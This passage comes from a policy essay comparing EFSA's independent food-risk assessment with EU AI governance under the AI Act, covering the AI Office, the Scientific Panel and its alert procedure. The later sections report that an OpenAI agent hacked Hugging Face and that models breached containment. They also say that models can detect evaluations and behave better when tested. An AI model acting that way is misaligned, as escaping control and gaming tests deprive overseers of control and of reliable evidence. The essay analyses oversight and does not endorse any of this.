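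The regulation also changed the management board, which since July 2022 has had one representative from each member state, two from the Commission, two from Parliament and four from consumer, environmental, farming and industry organisations. The Commission had also wanted national governments to nominate candidates for the scientific panels, but the final law left that out. This omission mattered more for EFSA's independence than the change to the board, because nominating panel candidates would have given governments much more influence over the scientific opinions than board seats do.

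### Public trust

In a 2019 EU Eurobarometer survey, 58% of about 27,700 respondents trusted EU institutions for information on food risks, compared with 82% for scientists and 36% for the food industry. In 2022, about two thirds of some 26,500 respondents trusted EU institutions.

These surveys, including the new edition that EFSA commissioned in 2025, cannot show that EFSA caused any change. The question is about "EU institutions", and many respondents may never have heard of EFSA. The series began in 2005, so there is no figure from before EFSA existed, and there is no comparable group of countries without such an agency. Between the 2019 and 2022 surveys, the Covid-19 pandemic began and the United Kingdom left the sample. Because Britons trusted EU institutions less than most Europeans did, their removal would have raised the average even if nobody had changed their mind.

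Economisti Associati credited the 2017 policy with improving EFSA's reputation among institutions, scientists and interest groups, but found no sign that public trust in the EU food safety system had improved over time. This is not very surprising, since few people read conflict-of-interest rules, and even among the organisations that deal with EFSA, only a minority knew of its annual reports on independence.

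EFSA also surveys its own audience. In 2025, 76% of more than 1,100 respondents were satisfied with its impartiality. Its partners, which include the scientists and national bodies that help produce its opinions, were the most satisfied group. Timeliness was among the lowest-rated qualities.

### The dispute over speed

Companies now complain more about delay. In FoodDrinkEurope's *Open letter* (May 2025), trade associations called for a "high-performing" EFSA and faster access to innovation. According to FoodNavigator's *EFSA puts F&B at ‘competitive disadvantage’* (2025), they wanted more advice before applying, more contact with EFSA during the assessment, and requests only for data essential to judging safety.

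EFSA met its deadlines for 89% of the opinions it adopted in 2025. But the time EFSA spends waiting for a company to supply missing data doesn't count toward the deadline, so an opinion that is on time can still take years. The backlog gives a better idea of the delays. The last column below shows the number of open questions divided by the number EFSA closed in 2025.

| Type of question | Closed in 2025 | Still open | Adopted on time | Years of work waiting |
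|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product applications other than pesticides | 300 | 698 | 92% | 2.3 |
| Pesticide applications | 58 | 345 | 69% | 5.9 |
| General scientific advice | 252 | 321 | 90% | 1.3 |

EFSA is not responsible for the whole backlog, because some of the open questions are still with national authorities, which carry out the first assessment of pesticides. The table also leaves out 1,548 questions about health claims for plant products, which have waited more than ten years for a decision from the risk managers.

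EFSA aims to cut the time it takes to answer questions by 20% between 2023 and the end of 2027. *Update on Speed of Risk Assessment* (de Sèze and Vagenende, 2026) sets out measures that include more help for applicants, a stricter approach to requests for missing data, and clearer guidance. It reports that clearer guidance on food enzymes led to fewer interruptions and faster assessments. Saving time in this way does not reduce rigour. Closer contact with applicants is riskier, since an agency that helps a company prepare its dossier may find it harder to reject that dossier later. EFSA publishes summaries of the advice it gives before an application. According to minutes from EFSA (2026), its board called for clear safeguards and insisted that scientific standards must not be relaxed for the sake of speed.

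The Commission had to evaluate EFSA's performance by 28 March 2026 and consider whether its mandate needed to change. Its public consultation drew 188 responses, including 59 from industry and 48 from public authorities, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025). Respondents rated EFSA's expertise highest on biological hazards and contaminants. A published version of the final evaluation is hard to find, and EFSA's board did not list it on its public agendas for March or June 2026.

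On 16 December 2025, before the evaluation was complete, the Commission proposed the Food and Feed Safety Omnibus, a package amending ten laws. It would make approvals of pesticide substances and feed additives indefinite by default, whereas the law now requires periodic renewal. The Commission argued that the package would save businesses and authorities up to €1 billion a year while keeping standards high.

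In June 2026 the consumer group foodwatch asked the European Ombudsman to find maladministration by the Commission. Its *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2026) objected that the Commission had consulted for only four weeks, on a page-and-a-half document, and had not assessed the effects on health and the environment. According to foodwatch, a Commission official conceded in the Dutch parliament that there was no hard evidence that protection would be maintained. The group also cited correspondence in which EFSA suggested that more staff could ease the pesticide backlog, an option the Commission had not included in its proposal.

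foodwatch is a campaigning organisation and wants the package withdrawn, but its complaint identifies a weakness in the division of labour. Trading regular reviews for speed is a political choice, and the Commission is entitled to propose it. How much protection would be lost is largely a scientific question, which risk managers can avoid by not asking it or by acting before the answer arrives. The Omnibus would also relax the rules on BSE. The Commission proposed changes to monitoring four months before EFSA published its opinion on the subject, and changes to the list of cattle organs banned from food while EFSA was still working on an opinion due in December 2026.

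## Applying the division to AI: the proposals and the EU AI Act

Proposals that name EFSA or the BSE crisis as a model for governing AI are hard to find. Several researchers want an independent EU agency for AI, but their models are other agencies, and writers who look to food safety mostly draw a different lesson from it. The EU AI Act did not create a separate body to assess risk. Its scientific advisers work for the Commission, which also enforces the rules for the most powerful models.

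### Proposals for an AI agency

In 2017, the European Parliament called for an EU agency for robotics and AI. The Commission considered this unnecessary and set up a group of expert advisers instead. SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, took up the idea again in a November 2020 brief, *A European Agency for AI*. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues worked it out in detail in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Their agency would be a separate legal entity that would run an alert system for AI risks and develop common criteria for assessing them. To design it, they studied EU bodies for energy regulation, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but they do not list EFSA among these models.

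The agency would also combine tasks that the General Food Law separates. Besides assessing risks, it would set benchmarks for enforcement and identify "red lines" for uses of AI that violate human rights or badly harm society. Where to draw these lines is largely a political judgement. A scientific committee would oversee the quality of the work, but a management board appointed by Parliament, the Council and the Commission would adopt the agency's opinions, a role EFSA's board does not have. Political appointees would therefore make the final decision on scientific conclusions, which EFSA's founders had tried to prevent.

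Stahl and colleagues also collected objections to creating any new body. It could duplicate the work of existing regulators, the AI industry could capture it, and its approval could give people false assurance that a system is safe.

Pavlidis (2024), in *Guardians of the Digital Frontier*, took banking as the model. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has supervised banks alongside national authorities, and Pavlidis wanted an AI agency to supervise high-risk companies directly in the same way. This is close to the opposite of EFSA, because a bank supervisor can give orders. After the AI Act became law, Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, considered how a stronger agency could improve risk assessment and make policy more coherent.

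Other writers draw on food safety more generally. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, with food examples from the United States, Denmark and Japan. They found that in all four industries government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that their products meet it, whereas AI developers mostly governed themselves. This comparison concerns the burden of proof, which the FDA illustrates as well as EFSA would.

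The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) cited Britain's Food Standards Agency, which was created in response to the BSE crisis, alongside regulators of medicines, transport, finance and energy. It argued that safety in these sectors covers more than extreme risks, and cautioned that AI has no perfect analogue.

In *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism in November 2026, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group recommended that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. This is closer to EFSA's reasoning, though EFSA's founders worried about governments as well as companies.

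### What the AI Act set up

An independent assessor would matter most for general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers of the most powerful ones, which the AI Act classes as having "systemic risk", must assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

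The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these models. The Act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, in a definition reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand access to models. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

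Article 68 of the Act provides for the AI Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 outside experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel advises on which models pose systemic risk, helps to develop methods for testing them, and can alert the AI Office to dangers. National authorities can also ask for its help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The Commission appointed the first 60 members on 1 June 2026, and they chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

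| | EFSA | AI Office and AI Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Its own | None; the AI Office is part of the Commission, and the panel advises it |
| Who appoints the experts | EFSA's management board | The Commission |
| Who frames the questions | Mainly the Commission; also Parliament, member states and EFSA itself | Mainly the AI Office; panel members can also start work themselves |
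| Are opinions published? | Yes, including minority views | Yes, with exceptions for trade secrets, confidential business information and the EU's strategic interests |
| Who decides | The Commission, member states, Parliament and the Council | The Commission, through the AI Office |

In both systems the scientists advise and the Commission has much of the power to act. For AI, the Commission also controls most of the assessment. It picks the experts and, after consulting the chair, assigns them to tasks. The AI Office evaluates models itself and runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. This arrangement is closer to the scientific committees that advised the Commission between 1997 and 2002 than to EFSA.

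In one respect, the AI Office resembles the Commission department that handled BSE before 1997, which also managed the beef market. The office both polices AI companies and promotes the European AI industry. For example, the European Commission announced that the office has invited European companies to present their products to the EU's network of digital innovation hubs. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the two goals may not conflict often yet, but they would if a European company built a dangerous model.

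The rules do limit each country to three nationals on the panel, so no government could dominate it as Britain dominated the BSE subgroup.

The exceptions to publication are more worrying. EFSA is not allowed to keep its conclusions about health effects secret. The AI rules contain no similar guarantee, and their exception for the "strategic interests of the Union" is vague enough to cover an embarrassing finding about a European model.

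### How an alert works

The panel is most independent when it issues what the law calls a qualified alert. Members can start preparing one on their own initiative if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A majority of the members, 31 of 60, must then approve it. The alert identifies the developer and sets out the facts and the reasons for concern.

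The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to act or close the case. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has that information. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk. Before using these powers, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

No official can veto an alert, which is a real protection, but the experts need the AI Office's agreement to get documents from a developer as evidence for one. A member appointed as rapporteur must first win the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can then refuse the request if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see what the developer sends, so most of the members who vote on an alert might have to trust three colleagues about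 the evidence. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work on their own initiative is unpaid.

The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. Alerts are also not on the list of documents it must publish, so the Office could close an alert without the public knowing about it.

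In its first months the panel has worked with the AI Office less formally. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. That summer an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. In this way they can raise matters that officials have overlooked. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also invited panel members to suggest topics for future work.

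The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office more power without making the panel more independent. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect those companies. It also becomes responsible for the outside checks that some high-risk systems need before sale, though the Commission must entrust the testing to certification bodies, which the developer pays. The amendments entitle the AI Office to adequate resources but leave Article 68 unchanged.

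### Two other bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, in some cases before their release, but does not regulate them. It belongs to a government department and depends largely on companies' voluntary cooperation for access. Like EFSA, it separates testing from regulation, but it is not independent of government.

The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts summarise existing research for governments and do not rule on particular models, so it resembles the UN's climate panel more than EFSA. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

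### Does the analogy hold?

AI has no equivalent of the standard tests and units that food assessors use, such as the tolerable daily intake. Even nuclear regulators can set numerical limits. Behrens and Özcan cite the American rule that the risk of reactor core damage must stay below one in 10,000 per year of operation. Nobody can estimate with similar confidence how often an AI agent will escape its developer's control. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the computation used in training, which is only a rough indicator of danger.

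Independent assessment can still be useful despite this serious difference. Southwood's group had no dose limit for BSE in 1989 either, but its warning would still have helped the public if ministers had repeated it. Settled methods also guarantee less than they seem to, as the dispute over bisphenol A showed. AI assessors cannot yet produce a number that a regulator could simply write into law, so expert judgement will count for more, and it will matter more who chooses the experts.

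A harder problem is that models can recognise tests. Bisphenol A's effect on a mouse doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing it, but an AI model that detects an evaluation may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A good result could then be uninformative, and repeating the test would not help. Assessors can partly compensate by studying incidents, monitoring models in use and examining their internal workings, all of which require much more access than running a test from outside. Monitoring may also be getting harder, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports to that effect.

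The comparison with food is fairly close on evidence, because companies in both industries know the most about their own products and pay for most of the tests. Outsiders sometimes have an advantage with AI, because they can try out a released model within hours, whereas a cancer study in rats takes about two years. But they cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally, or its training data and incident records, unless the company or the law gives them access. With glyphosate, IARC could at least reach its own conclusion from published research.

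Another common objection is that an agency would be too slow. EFSA took about seven years to re-evaluate bisphenol A, and a leading AI developer may release several models in one year. An agency that wrote a full opinion on each would always be late. It could instead assess methods, types of risk or a company's safety practices, which change more slowly, and keep short opinions for emergencies. EFSA issued one in September 2008, when it took about a week to advise on food containing Chinese milk powder contaminated with melamine. Short opinions rest on thinner evidence, however. In two weeks an agency could decide whether a model needs investigating, but it could rarely finish the investigation.

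Slow assessment also has different consequences for food and AI. A new food additive cannot go on sale until the EU authorises it, so a delay mainly hurts the company. The AI Act does not require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, so people are already using the model while the assessors work, and the public bears the risk of the delay.

It is also hard to find experts who understand the most advanced models and have no ties to the companies that make them. The Commission still filled 60 places, mostly with academics. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rules set no fixed waiting period after a job ends, whereas EFSA makes its experts wait two years after many kinds of interest end. At least two panel members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI, which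 probably makes them more useful because they have seen how a developer works from the inside. EFSA's stricter rules hampered recruitment, and similar rules would probably do the same in AI. The Commission's more lenient rule seems defensible as long as members' declarations of interest are complete and public.

The strongest argument against copying EFSA is that separation could leave the assessor powerless. The AI Office can demand information from a developer and follow up with fines, and moving its scientists to a separate agency could cut them off from that power. The Red Book's warning about assessors who lose contact with regulators also applies. But a law could give an independent agency its own right to obtain data and test models, and leave decisions about restrictions to the Commission. EFSA has managed without the power to ban anything mainly because many products need authorisation,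 and companies must submit a dossier to get it. An AI agency with neither a right of access nor an authorisation system would have to rely on developers' goodwill, as the UK institute largely does.

Developers often assess their own models and decide whether to release them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is meant to separate these roles within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that the risk management works. This resembles the "functional separation" that Codex adopted for food in 1997, except that Codex was writing for governments, while everyone involved here works for a company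 that profits from the release.

In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised in November 2026, three civil society groups objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computation a developer used and how its models performed in safety tests. The AI Office already has the legal powers to begin this work without a new agency, but with 36 evaluators it will not be able to assess many models.
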